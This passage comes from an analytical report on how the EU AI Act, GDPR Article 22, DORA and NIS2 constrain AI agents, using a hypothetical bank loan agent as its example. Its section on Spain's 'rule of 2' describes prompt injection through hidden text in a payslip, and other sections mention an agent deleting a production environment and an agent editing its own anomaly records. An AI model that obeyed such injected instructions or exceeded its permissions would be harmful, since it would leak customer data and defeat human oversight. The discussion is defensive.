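Drift is the most likely of the three to count as a substantial modification, and the hardest to prove. Bristows points out that all three may look identical from the outside. An officer sees only that the agent now approves more applications from nurses, which could result from a tested adjustment or from the skipped income check. The firm recommends that providers take regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, compare its behaviour with a baseline from the original assessment, and have the system flag any difference above a threshold. This is sensible engineering, but the Act does not say where the threshold should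 be. If it is too low, routine changes in workload will trigger legal reviews, and if it is too high, the agent can change a great deal before anyone has to reassess it.

It may also be unclear who is responsible. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. This rule is easy to apply when the bank's engineers connect a new database, but harder when the agent's behaviour has changed because of what it remembered from the bank's files. The provider can then blame the files, and the bank can blame the design of the memory. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, and they would be a good place to settle this question.

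### The standards in late 2026

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specifications that engineers can build to. As of October 2026, only one had been published for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists the standards on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity as still under development in July.

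These three drafts matter most for overseeing agents:

| Draft standard | Progress in 2026 | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | Published for comment in Germany on 7 August; comments closed on 7 October | Ways to oversee a system, including where real-time intervention is infeasible |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Sent to national standards bodies for comment in May | Providers must take autonomy and adaptiveness into account when they identify risks |
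| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Slovenian edition of the draft dated July | Where to enforce limits on an agent's access to tools |

The dates for the last two come from CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC are the European standards bodies responsible for the drafts, and SIST is their Slovenian member. The risk management standard also covers risks to fundamental rights. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, explains that the standard includes methods for deciding whether a provider's measures reduce risk to an acceptable level.

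The Future Society, a research organisation where Gardhouse and Oueslati both work, concluded in a June 2025 report, *Ahead of the Curve*, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues quote this conclusion but are somewhat more hopeful, because the drafters have publicly recognised that agents need particular attention. The report carries less weight because Oueslati co-wrote it and both 2026 critiques, so the three are not independent findings, and because it appeared more than a year before the current oversight draft.

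The procedure for adopting standards adds to the concern. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that delayed standards could skip the final vote if the comment round ended positively, with any comments held over for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, a bank or researcher who spotted a problem with agents in September may have to wait until the second edition for it to be addressed. Nannini and colleagues report a similar lag in cybersecurity, where two major surveys of attacks on agents came out too late to influence the draft they examined.

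Even a finished standard may leave many questions unanswered. For accuracy, Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the standard offers metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. Until the standards are ready, providers can use guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a set of practical recommendations that AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote for this interim period.

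### The reply: oversee the actions one by one

Defenders of Article 14 answer that the critics assume one person must supervise an entire agent, which the Act does not require. Since oversight has to match risk and autonomy, a provider can set it separately for each type of action. Bristows suggests three tiers: routine actions run automatically and leave a log, more significant ones go to a named approver, and the most serious or irreversible ones need formal sign-off or are blocked. The limits belong in the software around the model, which pauses a risky action until someone approves it, because the model might ignore an instruction to ask first.

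For the loan agent, this could mean looking up a credit record or asking for a missing payslip without approval. An officer would confirm each rejection before the letter goes out. The agent would have no technical means to change a customer's existing loan. The officer would then review perhaps forty rejections a day instead of thousands of database queries, and could consider each one.

This is a good answer to the problem of irreversible actions, and it preserves most of an agent's value. It is less convincing where harm builds up through steps that look harmless one at a time. The loan agent picked up the wrong person's debts when it looked up a second spelling of a name, which any sensible scheme would put in the routine tier. The officer who confirms the rejection will catch the mistake only if the file shows which record the debts came from. Whoever approves an agent's decision therefore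 needs to see the steps behind it as well as the conclusion, in a form they can check in a few minutes.

The method also depends on knowing the agent's actions in advance. A provider can rank ten tools by risk, but an agent that writes and runs its own code can do almost anything the computer allows. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft cybersecurity standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk. The provider can confine such an agent to an isolated test environment or require approval each time it runs code, but requiring approval would bring back the bottleneck.

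## The view that data protection law sets the firmest limit

Since 2018, the GDPR has restricted what software may decide about people, whereas the AI Act's oversight duties will not bind the bank until December 2027. Those who see data protection law as the firmest limit on agents care as much about the type of rule as about the date. Article 14 of the AI Act allows the loan agent to reject applicants as long as somebody can oversee it, but Article 22 of the GDPR bars it from rejecting them on its own unless the bank can rely on an exception. The civil liberties network EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus*, calls Article 22 "one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making".

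The idea is much older than AI agents. The EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a similar rule, and France had one in 1978.

### The three conditions

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If any of these conditions is missing, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does.

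The GDPR does not define "decision", but recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the loan agent's rejection letter clearly qualifies. Most of the steps before the letter do not, since querying a database or trying another spelling of a name does not decide anything about the applicant. It is less clear whether moving an application into a slower queue or asking for three more payslips counts as a decision, because these steps treat the applicant differently without deciding on the loan.

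The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes decisions with meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person with the authority, competence and information to change the outcome. Article 22 still applies to the bank if a clerk approves every letter without reading it.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. In guidelines revised in 2018, the national data protection authorities said it includes decisions that seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Refusing a loan or a job normally meets this test. Showing someone an advertisement usually does not, but the authorities thought it might if, for example, advertisers regularly targeted a person in financial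 difficulty with high-interest loans.

Whether Article 22 applies does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. A simple script that rejects everyone below a fixed income falls outside the AI Act, but Article 22 covers it just as it covers the loan agent. The rule is therefore hard to evade by redesigning the technology. Even a very autonomous agent stays outside the rule if it makes no important decisions about people.

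### A prohibition with three exceptions

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" such decisions. Read alone, this wording might suggest a right that applies only when someone invokes it, like the right to object to direct marketing. The bank could then let its agent reject everybody and offer a human decision only to the few who asked for one.

The data protection authorities rejected this reading in their guidelines, and so did the EU's Court of Justice in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. The Court described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody invokes the right. The bank therefore needs an exception before its agent handles the first application, and an authority can intervene without a complaint.

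Of the three exceptions, the most obvious one for a lender covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person concerned. Under the 2018 guidelines, an automated decision is not necessary if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. But the authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. By the same reasoning, an online lender with a very large number of applications has a better case than a small bank whose officers could easily handle theirs.

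The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, for instance to detect tax evasion, as long as that law also contains suitable safeguards. The available exceptions therefore differ between countries. The third exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given. That is doubtful if an applicant who refuses cannot get a loan, so a bank that relies on consent would be wise to offer a human decision instead.

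If the bank uses the contract or consent exception, it must give applicants at least the right to have a person intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Someone whom the agent has confused with a namesake could then have an officer review the file, and could explain that the debts belong to someone else and ask for a new decision. These safeguards are useful, but they come after the rejection and don't help people who assume the bank was right and so never ask.

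Sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or trade union membership, receives extra protection. A solely automated decision may rely on it only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases the bank needs further safeguards. These rules are harder to follow with agents than with conventional scoring programs, which use a fixed set of inputs from which the bank can exclude sensitive data. The loan agent might read three months of bank statements, which may show union dues or payments to a clinic. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact can count as sensitive data. An agent could therefore base a refusal on protected information even if no one instructed it to look for any.

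### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a large German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a person whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

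The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court held in case C-634/21 that a credit agency takes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on its score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The processing was automated because SCHUFA produced the score by profiling. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

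The Court's second reason, which is probably more important for agents, was to prevent companies from escaping Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, applicants could demand an explanation only from the lender, which generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The agency, which does know, would owe them no such explanation.

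The judgment did not ban credit scoring. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German provision on scoring was a valid exception. The judgment also did not specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score. "Almost all cases" was enough, but the Court did not say whether seven cases in ten would be.

### Chains of agents in which an early step settles the outcome

Suppose the bank splits its loan agent into four agents, which separately handle documents, databases, scores and letters. If no person takes part, *SCHUFA* adds little, because the bank controls the whole chain and the letter at the end is already a solely automated decision. The bank therefore needs an exception for it.

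The judgment matters more if another company runs the scoring agent for its own purposes and a bank officer makes the final decision. If the officer nearly always follows the score, the scoring company counts as having made the decision and must comply with Article 22. It may struggle to find an exception, since applicants have no contract with it. However, the article refers to a contract with "a data controller", so the company could argue that the applicant's contract with the bank is enough. If the scoring company only processes data on the bank's instructions, it is a processor, and the bank remains responsible as controller.

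An early step can also settle the outcome inside one company. The document agent might mark some applications as incomplete and close them after ten days. That sorting decides the outcome for those applicants, even if officers carefully consider every other file. Similarly, a recruitment agent that shows a manager only the top twenty of five hundred candidates has rejected the other 480 on its own, though the manager's choice among the twenty may be entirely human.

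It is less clear how far back in a chain of steps this reasoning applies. If the loan agent picks the wrong person's credit record, that choice may determine the score, which determines the letter. It seems more natural to treat the choice of record as part of the processing that led to the decision than as a decision in its own right, because the agent was still establishing a fact and had not begun to evaluate the applicant. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since either way the bank is responsible for the accuracy of the data and has to explain how it reached the result.

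Under Article 22, as interpreted in *SCHUFA*, the bank must know which step effectively determines the outcome, but a person need not watch every step. This partly addresses the critics' complaint about the AI Act that one person cannot supervise thirty steps. However, the determining step can be hard to identify if the agent chooses a different route for each applicant.

### What the bank must explain

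People subject to such a decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer might not pay. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached this result, but the agency cited trade secrets.

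The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied when it used the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and in a form the person can understand. A formula or an algorithm is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the data would have led to a different outcome.

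For the loan agent, such an explanation might be that the bank counted €14,000 of existing debt and would have approved the loan without that debt. An applicant with no debts would recognise the mistake. A complete log of the agent's thirty steps could contain the same fact and still fail the Court's test, because few applicants would find it.

But the bank would have to know that its explanation is true. With a scoring formula, it can change the debt figure to zero and recalculate to see whether the result changes. An agent built on a language model may follow different steps the second time, or give a different answer to the same question, so the bank might have to run the altered application several times. It also cannot rely on the reasons the agent gives when asked, because a language model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it produced the result. The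 Court's word "actually" makes this a legal problem too. A bank that cannot reconstruct why its agent rejected someone will struggle to comply, and the Court did not accept complexity as an excuse.

On trade secrets, the Court required case-by-case balancing. A company that considers some information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did. This procedure works if the company has the information. A bank that rents an agent built on another firm's model can submit its own logs and instructions, but not details the model's developer never gave it.

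### The Spanish guidance and its "rule of 2"

Both judgments concern credit agencies with fairly conventional scoring methods. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance applying the GDPR specifically to agents. The guidance suggests a simple limit on what an agent should be able to do without supervision.

This "rule of 2" comes from IT security, and researchers at Meta had published a version for AI agents in October 2025. An agent should have no more than two of the following three capabilities unless a person supervises it:

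- processing input from sources the company cannot trust
- accessing sensitive systems or private data
- changing something outside itself or communicating with the outside world.

The rule exists because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An applicant could put white text in a payslip telling the agent to approve the loan or email another customer's file to a given address. If the agent cannot read outside documents, the instruction never reaches it. If it has no access to private data, it has little to leak, and if it cannot send or change anything, it cannot carry out the instruction.

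The loan agent has all three capabilities: it reads documents from strangers, consults credit records and sends letters. The bank could have an officer approve the letters before they go out, or let one agent read the documents and pass only a few checked figures to a second agent with database access. The second solution works only if the channel between the agents is narrow, because free text could carry the hidden instruction to the second agent.

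The rule of 2 is in some ways a broader limit on agents than Article 22. It applies before anything has gone wrong and whether or not the agent takes significant decisions, so it would also restrict a personal assistant that reads and can reply to emails. But it is guidance from one national authority, and a company that ignores it does not automatically break the law. Its legal force comes indirectly from the GDPR's general duties to secure personal data and to build data protection into a system's design. A company that gave an agent all three capabilities and then suffered a predictable attack would struggle to show that it had met those duties.

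### The fight over amending Article 22

Whether Article 22 remains the firmest limit depends partly on the Digital Omnibus bill on data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to replace the article's first two paragraphs, but the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the governments' first draft, strikes out the Commission's wording. That wording would have turned people's right not to be subject to automated decisions into a rule that such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applied. The contract exception would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

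The governments' February draft removed the amendment. In March, EDRi welcomed this and several other deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But in April the Council's presidency brought back a weaker version of the amendment. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for the member states, attributes the new version to requests from several governments. It describes this version as a prohibition with limited exceptions that keeps the "rights-based nature" of the current rule.

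| Version | Does it still give people a right? | Can a decision be "necessary" for a contract if a person could have taken it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Yes | Open to dispute; the authorities consider whether a less intrusive method would be effective |
| Commission, November 2025 | No, it permits automated decisions only under the exceptions | Yes, under the article itself |
| Council, February 2026 | Yes, the amendment is gone | As today |
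| Council, April to June 2026 | Yes | Yes, but only under a recital |

The Council's compromise text of 21 May 2026 keeps the present wording of the three exceptions and drops the Commission's phrase about other means from the article. But recital 38 would make clear that an automated decision can still be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The next draft changed neither the article nor the recital, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note of 11 June.

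The governments then agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October (ST 14756/26). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* focuses on cookies, pseudonymised data and AI training, which suggests that Article 22 was not among the main disputes at the end. The mandate probably keeps both the right-based wording and the recital from June.

The change from a right to a permission attracted much of the criticism, but it may be the less important of the two points, because a rule that allows automated decisions "only where" an exception applies still prohibits all others. Courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and the GDPR gives people a judicial remedy when a company infringes their rights. Removing the word "right" could therefore have weakened the arguments for a narrow interpretation and for a remedy, even though the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision would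 have remained.

The meaning of "necessary" matters more to the bank. At present, it has to consider whether a process involving its officers would work well enough. Under the Commission's text, automation could count as necessary even if officers were available to make the decision. In its recital, the Commission asked companies to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* solutions, so the bank would compare its loan agent only with other software. It could then run the agent from start to finish under the contract exception, involving a person only if a rejected applicant asked.

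Supporters have a reasonable argument for this. A person could in principle take almost any decision that a company automates, as clerks did with loans before computers. If that possibility alone made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would cover almost nothing. The Commission said its change would increase legal certainty, and the Council's presidency expected the clarification to make the exception easier to use. Some governments wanted the GDPR changes as a whole to go further, and the presidency reported in June that they doubted whether its text simplified the rules enough. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv accused the Council of backing away from simplification and taking a step in completely the wrong direction.

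The reply is that the authorities' current test is less strict than supporters suggest. A company must show that no less intrusive method would be effective, not that no person could take the decision, and the example of the overwhelmed employer shows that volume can be a good reason to automate. An amendment that removes the human alternative from the comparison would therefore go beyond clarifying the rule, because companies would no longer have to show why they could not involve a person beforehand.

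Data protection authorities influenced the outcome too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the bill on 10 February 2026. The presidency said it had considered their opinion further when preparing the April text. The Council's May draft would keep the Board's task of writing guidelines on the conditions for decisions based on profiling, which could give the authorities another chance to define "necessary".

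Moving the relaxation from the article to a recital probably makes less difference than the presidency implied. Recitals are not binding, and a court cannot use one to contradict an article, but courts regularly use them to interpret vague words such as "necessary". A bank defending its loan agent would cite recital 38. EDRi's relief in March was about a draft without any such clarification, so it does not extend to the later texts.

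In *AI*, the privacy group noyb attacked the October mandate for creating "massive loopholes for AI", referring to AI companies' use of Europeans' data. In Parliament, negotiators from the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The current Article 22 applies in the meantime.

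Another part of the bill would change when companies may refuse requests for access to data, which could affect automated decisions almost as much. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse a request, or charge a fee, if someone abused the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". That might have included a rejected applicant who wanted an explanation in order to sue the bank for discrimination. The Council's May text instead required the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, but its recital gave an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as an example. In June, some governments wanted to require only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was abusive. The presidency objected that this would affect people's ability to use their rights and did not match recent case law, but it still asked governments to state their preference. If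 companies could easily refuse such requests, the Court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet* would help applicants much less.

### Agents that decide nothing about people

There is a strong case that Article 22 sets the firmest limit on decisions about individuals' loans, jobs, insurance and similar matters. The Court of Justice has interpreted it broadly, and it applies whatever technology a company uses. It is also already in force, so the bank cannot wait until December 2027 to find out whether it may automate its rejections.

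But few agent tasks involve decisions of this kind. An agent that writes code, reconciles invoices or restarts a server may handle names and email addresses, and the GDPR limits which of these it may collect, how long the company may keep them and what the agent may use them for. Article 22 does not apply, because nobody's loan, job or legal position depends on the result.

Companies do not have this right, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. If the bank's agent refuses credit to a limited company, the company cannot demand a human decision under Article 22, even if the refusal drives it out of business, whereas a self-employed plumber who applies in their own name can. The position is less clear for an owner who personally guarantees a company's loan. The agent processes the owner's personal data, but its decision formally concerns the company, and it is debatable whether the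 decision affects the owner directly enough for Article 22 to apply.

A related gap could open if the bank replaces names with codes before sending files to an outside firm's agent, so that the firm never learns whom it is scoring. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic means of identifying the people it describes. The Council's proposed Article 29a would build on that ruling and have the European Data Protection Board issue an opinion on how to apply it. The bank would still be responsible for its own decision, but an applicant might be unable to demand an explanation from the scoring firm. The Court tried to close a similar gap in *SCHUFA*.

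Article 22 also applies to each decision separately. A shopping agent that shows someone slightly worse offers every day may cost them more over a year than one refused phone contract, even though no single offer has a significant effect. Where an exception applies, the article doesn't limit how the agent reaches its decision. With valid consent and working safeguards, the loan agent may plan its own steps, choose its own tools and process a thousand applications an hour.

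The GDPR does require some checks in advance. Before using the loan agent, the bank must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned and how the bank will reduce them. The Council's June text would replace the 27 national lists of high-risk processing with a single European one. But these assessments concern risks to people, so a company could do one well and still connect its agent to systems it should not be able to change. The bank's agent could overload a payment system or wipe a server full of code without deciding anything about anyone, and Article 22 would not prevent either.

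## The view that security and resilience law limits agents most

An agent without the password to a server cannot wipe it, whatever its instructions. People who approach agents from the security side therefore care more about an agent's access than about which decisions it may take. They look at which databases it can read, which systems it can change, how much money it can move and whether staff can shut it down. DORA and NIS2 regulate these things, so on this view they limit agents more than the AI Act or the GDPR does.

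Nobody seems to have set out this view as a whole. Its parts come from financial supervisors, who treat AI as one more technology that banks must control, and from security researchers, who want limits on an agent to be built into the systems around it.

The main argument for this view is that DORA covers every agent a bank runs, including those that restart servers or reconcile invoices. Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act's oversight duties normally don't apply to such agents. DORA is also already in force, while the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) describes the banks' relief at the postponement, which did not change their duties under DORA.

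### The board and the inventory

Under Article 5 of DORA, a bank's board must approve and oversee the bank's arrangements for ICT risk, and it bears "the ultimate responsibility" for managing that risk. Board members must also keep their knowledge up to date through regular training. If the loan agent leaked customer files, they could not defend themselves by saying that the engineers had connected it without asking.

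Under DORA, a bank's board must set the level of ICT risk the bank will tolerate, but it does not have to approve each agent. It could decide, for example, that no agent may move customers' money without confirmation. Because each board chooses its own level, two banks can lawfully give the same agent very different amounts of freedom.

Article 8 requires the bank to keep an inventory of the business functions that depend on ICT, the assets that support them and the links between those assets. For the loan agent, the inventory would list the model, the customer database, the connection to the credit agency, the letter system and the suppliers involved. The bank must update the inventory and assess the risk at every major change. It therefore has good reason to stop an agent from connecting to new tools by itself until someone has assessed them.

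The inventory also shows which agents face the stricter rules. These apply to ICT that supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would materially damage the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial law. Consumer lending is surely such a function for a bank that depends on it for income. Tidying server logs is not, but an agent that does this with administrator rights on the lending servers may still need strict treatment because it could break them.

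### Access control and least privilege

Article 9 requires the bank to limit access to what is needed for "legitimate and approved functions". The Commission's technical standard on ICT risk management under DORA turns this into more specific rules, including least privilege, which gives each user of a system only the access rights its task requires.

An agent acts by sending requests to other systems, identifying itself with a credential such as a digital key. The receiving system checks what that credential permits. Suppose the bank has an agent that pays supplier invoices, and the payment system accepts up to €5,000 per payment from the agent's account. When an invoice for €12,000 arrives, the agent may conclude that the payment is urgent, or a forged email from the chief executive may order it to pay at once. In either case, the payment system refuses the request because it exceeds the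 limit and passes it to an employee with a higher limit, so even an otherwise autonomous agent needs a human for this payment.

The limit has to cover more than single payments, or the agent could pay the invoice in three parts of €4,000. A daily cap for each supplier would prevent this. The technical standard also tells banks to avoid combinations of access rights that someone could use to get around controls. An agent that can both add suppliers to the database and pay them has such a combination, because a forged invoice could lead it to create a false supplier and pay it. The bank should give one of these rights to another person or system.

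An agent should have its own account, because the standard requires unique identification of the people and systems that access the bank's information, and requires users to be identifiable for their actions at all times. Letting an agent log in as the employee it works for takes no setup, but it gives the agent all of that employee's rights, most of which it doesn't need, and nobody can then tell from the logs which of the two did what. The bank must review access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

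These limits must sit outside the model, in the payment system, which compares the payment with the limit and gets the same result every time. If the bank instead writes "never pay more than €5,000" into the agent's instructions, the language model processes that rule as text, like the invoice and the forged email. It cannot reliably tell the bank's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a document, which is the weakness behind the Spanish "rule of 2". It may also misread the amount or treat an emergency as an exception.

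Nannini and colleagues say that one of the main cybersecurity challenges of agents is using controls outside the model to keep an agent's privileges to a minimum. They argue that any standard on the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement would have to address the permissions of tool-using systems at the architectural level. That requirement is not yet binding and will cover only high-risk systems, whereas DORA already requires banks to control access.

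Least privilege works best when the bank knows in advance what the agent will need. The bank could give the loan agent access to one applicant's file at a time, with a credential that expires when the file closes. But companies use agents partly because agents work out for themselves how to reach a goal, and every permission the bank withholds leaves the agent fewer ways to do so. Permission to search the credit agency's records under a second spelling let the loan agent find a stranger's debts, but it also lets the agent find an applicant's real record when it is filed under a misspelt name.

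### Changes, tests and shutdown

DORA requires banks to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their ICT systems. Under the AI Act, a provider has to decide whether a change is substantial, but DORA's rule has no such threshold. The technical standard also requires the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request it and carry it out, so a coding agent at a bank should not write, approve and release the same change. That separation might prevent accidents like the one in which Amazon's agent Kiro deleted a live production environment.

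In an emergency, a bank may make a change first and approve it afterwards. An agent that repairs outages overnight could rely on this exception routinely unless the bank has defined an emergency narrowly.

Change control is harder when someone else makes the change. If the developer of a rented model updates it without notice, the bank cannot test the new version before using it, so it needs a contract that guarantees advance notice and, ideally, continued access to the old version for some time. Gradual drift is even harder to control, because a note that the loan agent stores in its memory is data and probably not a software change in the ordinary sense.

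The bank may still notice drift through the monitoring that Article 10 requires, which includes thresholds for automatic alerts. The technical standard also requires the bank to protect records of anomalies from tampering, so an agent should not be able to edit the records of its own unusual behaviour. But these rules mainly concern intrusions, data losses, outages and disrupted transactions, so a slow rise in approvals for nurses might not trigger an alert.

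Independent testers, from inside or outside the bank, must test every system that supports a critical or important function at least once a year. Supervisors also select some institutions for a tougher test, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. Testers of the loan agent could submit a payslip containing a hidden instruction and see whether the agent follows it. If the agent ignored the instruction once, that would prove little, because it might follow the same instruction on another attempt. Testers would therefore have to repeat the attack many times.

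The technical standard's rules on testing new systems also apply, in proportion to risk, to systems that staff outside the IT department build or manage. A bank may therefore have to test an agent that one of its lending managers built in an afternoon with office tools.

The bank must also be able to carry on without the agent. DORA requires it to have continuity plans, test them yearly, and keep backups that it restores on systems physically and logically separate from the originals. If the bank applies least privilege to the backups too, an agent that wipes a server cannot wipe the copies. The bank must design its network so that it can cut connections instantly to stop a problem from spreading. This is the closest DORA comes to requiring an off switch for agents. But switching off the loan agent is realistic only if the bank can still decide applications, so it needs either a second system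 or enough employees who still know how to assess a loan.

### Renting an agent or a model

Many banks will rent the model, and often the whole agent. DORA defines ICT services as digital and data services provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis, which fits a model that the bank uses over the internet. A bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers probably avoids most of the supplier rules for that model, but it has to secure and maintain everything itself.

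The sector's dependence on suppliers is a weakness. In their first annual report, the European supervisors traced about a third of ICT failures to other companies (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

Under Article 28, the bank remains fully responsible for complying with DORA when it uses a supplier. It must check the supplier before signing and be able to end the contract if, for example, the supplier seriously breaks the law or shows weaknesses in its security. If the agent supports a critical or important function, Article 29 also requires the bank to consider how easily it could replace the supplier and whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the service. The loan agent's chain might run from the bank to a software company, then to a model developer, and then to the cloud company whose servers run the model.

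Under Article 30, every ICT contract must describe the service, name the countries where the supplier processes data and oblige the supplier to help when an incident occurs. For critical or important functions, the contract must also set performance targets, require the supplier to take part in the attack tests on live systems and give the bank and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". If inspections would affect the rights of other customers, the parties may agree on another form of assurance.

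An audit could show who at the supplier can read applicants' files and how the supplier tests its updates. It would be much less useful for explaining why the model treated one applicant differently from another. A small bank may also struggle to get these terms from a large model developer, particularly when its contract is with a software company in between. If it cannot get them, it should not use that developer's model for lending. The supplier rules can therefore keep an agent out of a bank without regulating what the agent may decide.

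For critical or important functions, the bank also needs a tested exit plan. It must identify alternatives and be able to switch to them without disrupting its services. Two models with the same instructions can assess the same applicant differently, so a bank that changes models has to test the whole agent again. The exit plan requirement makes it risky to build an agent that works with only one developer's model.

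Finally, the bank must keep a register of all its ICT contracts, mark those that support critical or important functions and show the register to its supervisor on request. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the three European authorities started from these registers when they chose which suppliers to oversee directly.

### Model developers are not yet under direct supervision

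The authorities designated 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* confirmed on 3 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. When a bank rents a model through a designated cloud company, the cloud company is supervised, but that supervision does not extend to a separate company that developed the model.

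Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining but that there was no timetable.

Article 31 lists the criteria for designation: how much damage the supplier's failure would do to financial services, how important its customers are, how far they rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it is to replace. Indirect reliance through subcontractors counts, which matters because many banks use a model inside another company's product. Changing models means retesting every agent, which weakens the argument a developer could make that banks can switch to a competitor. Suppliers may also apply for designation, and the authorities then have six months to decide.

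Designation would give the authorities power to demand information, inspect the developer and issue recommendations, with fines in some circumstances. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of supervisors for this work at about 30 from 2026, which is few for 19 large companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that control over American cloud companies could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

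DORA does put strong pressure on designated suppliers from outside the EU in one way, since financial firms may use them only if they set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. But supervisors would assess whether the developer is reliable enough for the financial sector to depend on, not whether a bank's agent may reject applicants.

### NIS2 outside the financial sector

For a telecoms company that uses the loan agent, the corresponding duties come from NIS2. Article 20 makes management bodies approve the company's cybersecurity measures, oversee them and attend training. Member states must ensure that these bodies can be held liable if the company breaches its security duties. If other measures have failed at an essential entity, the authorities can seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from managerial work.

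Article 21 requires measures appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and lists ten areas they must cover at a minimum. These include incident handling, encryption, staff training and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. The areas most relevant to agents resemble DORA's but are much less detailed.

| Subject | DORA, for a bank | NIS2, for a telecoms company |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Least privilege, separation of duties, regular reviews of access rights | Policies on access control and management of assets |
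| Changes and tests | Independent approval of changes; yearly tests of systems for critical or important functions | Security in buying, developing and maintaining systems; procedures to assess whether measures work |
| Continuity | Yearly tests of plans; restoration on separate systems | Backups, disaster recovery and crisis management |
| Suppliers | Register, prescribed contract terms, audit rights and exit plans | Security in relationships with direct suppliers |

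National laws may add detail, and the European Commission has written more specific rules for some digital businesses. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) covers cloud companies, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks, among others, and its annex includes the principle of least privilege. The cloud company that hosts the loan agent must therefore follow that principle, while a water company with an agent in its control room may have only a general duty to have an access policy.

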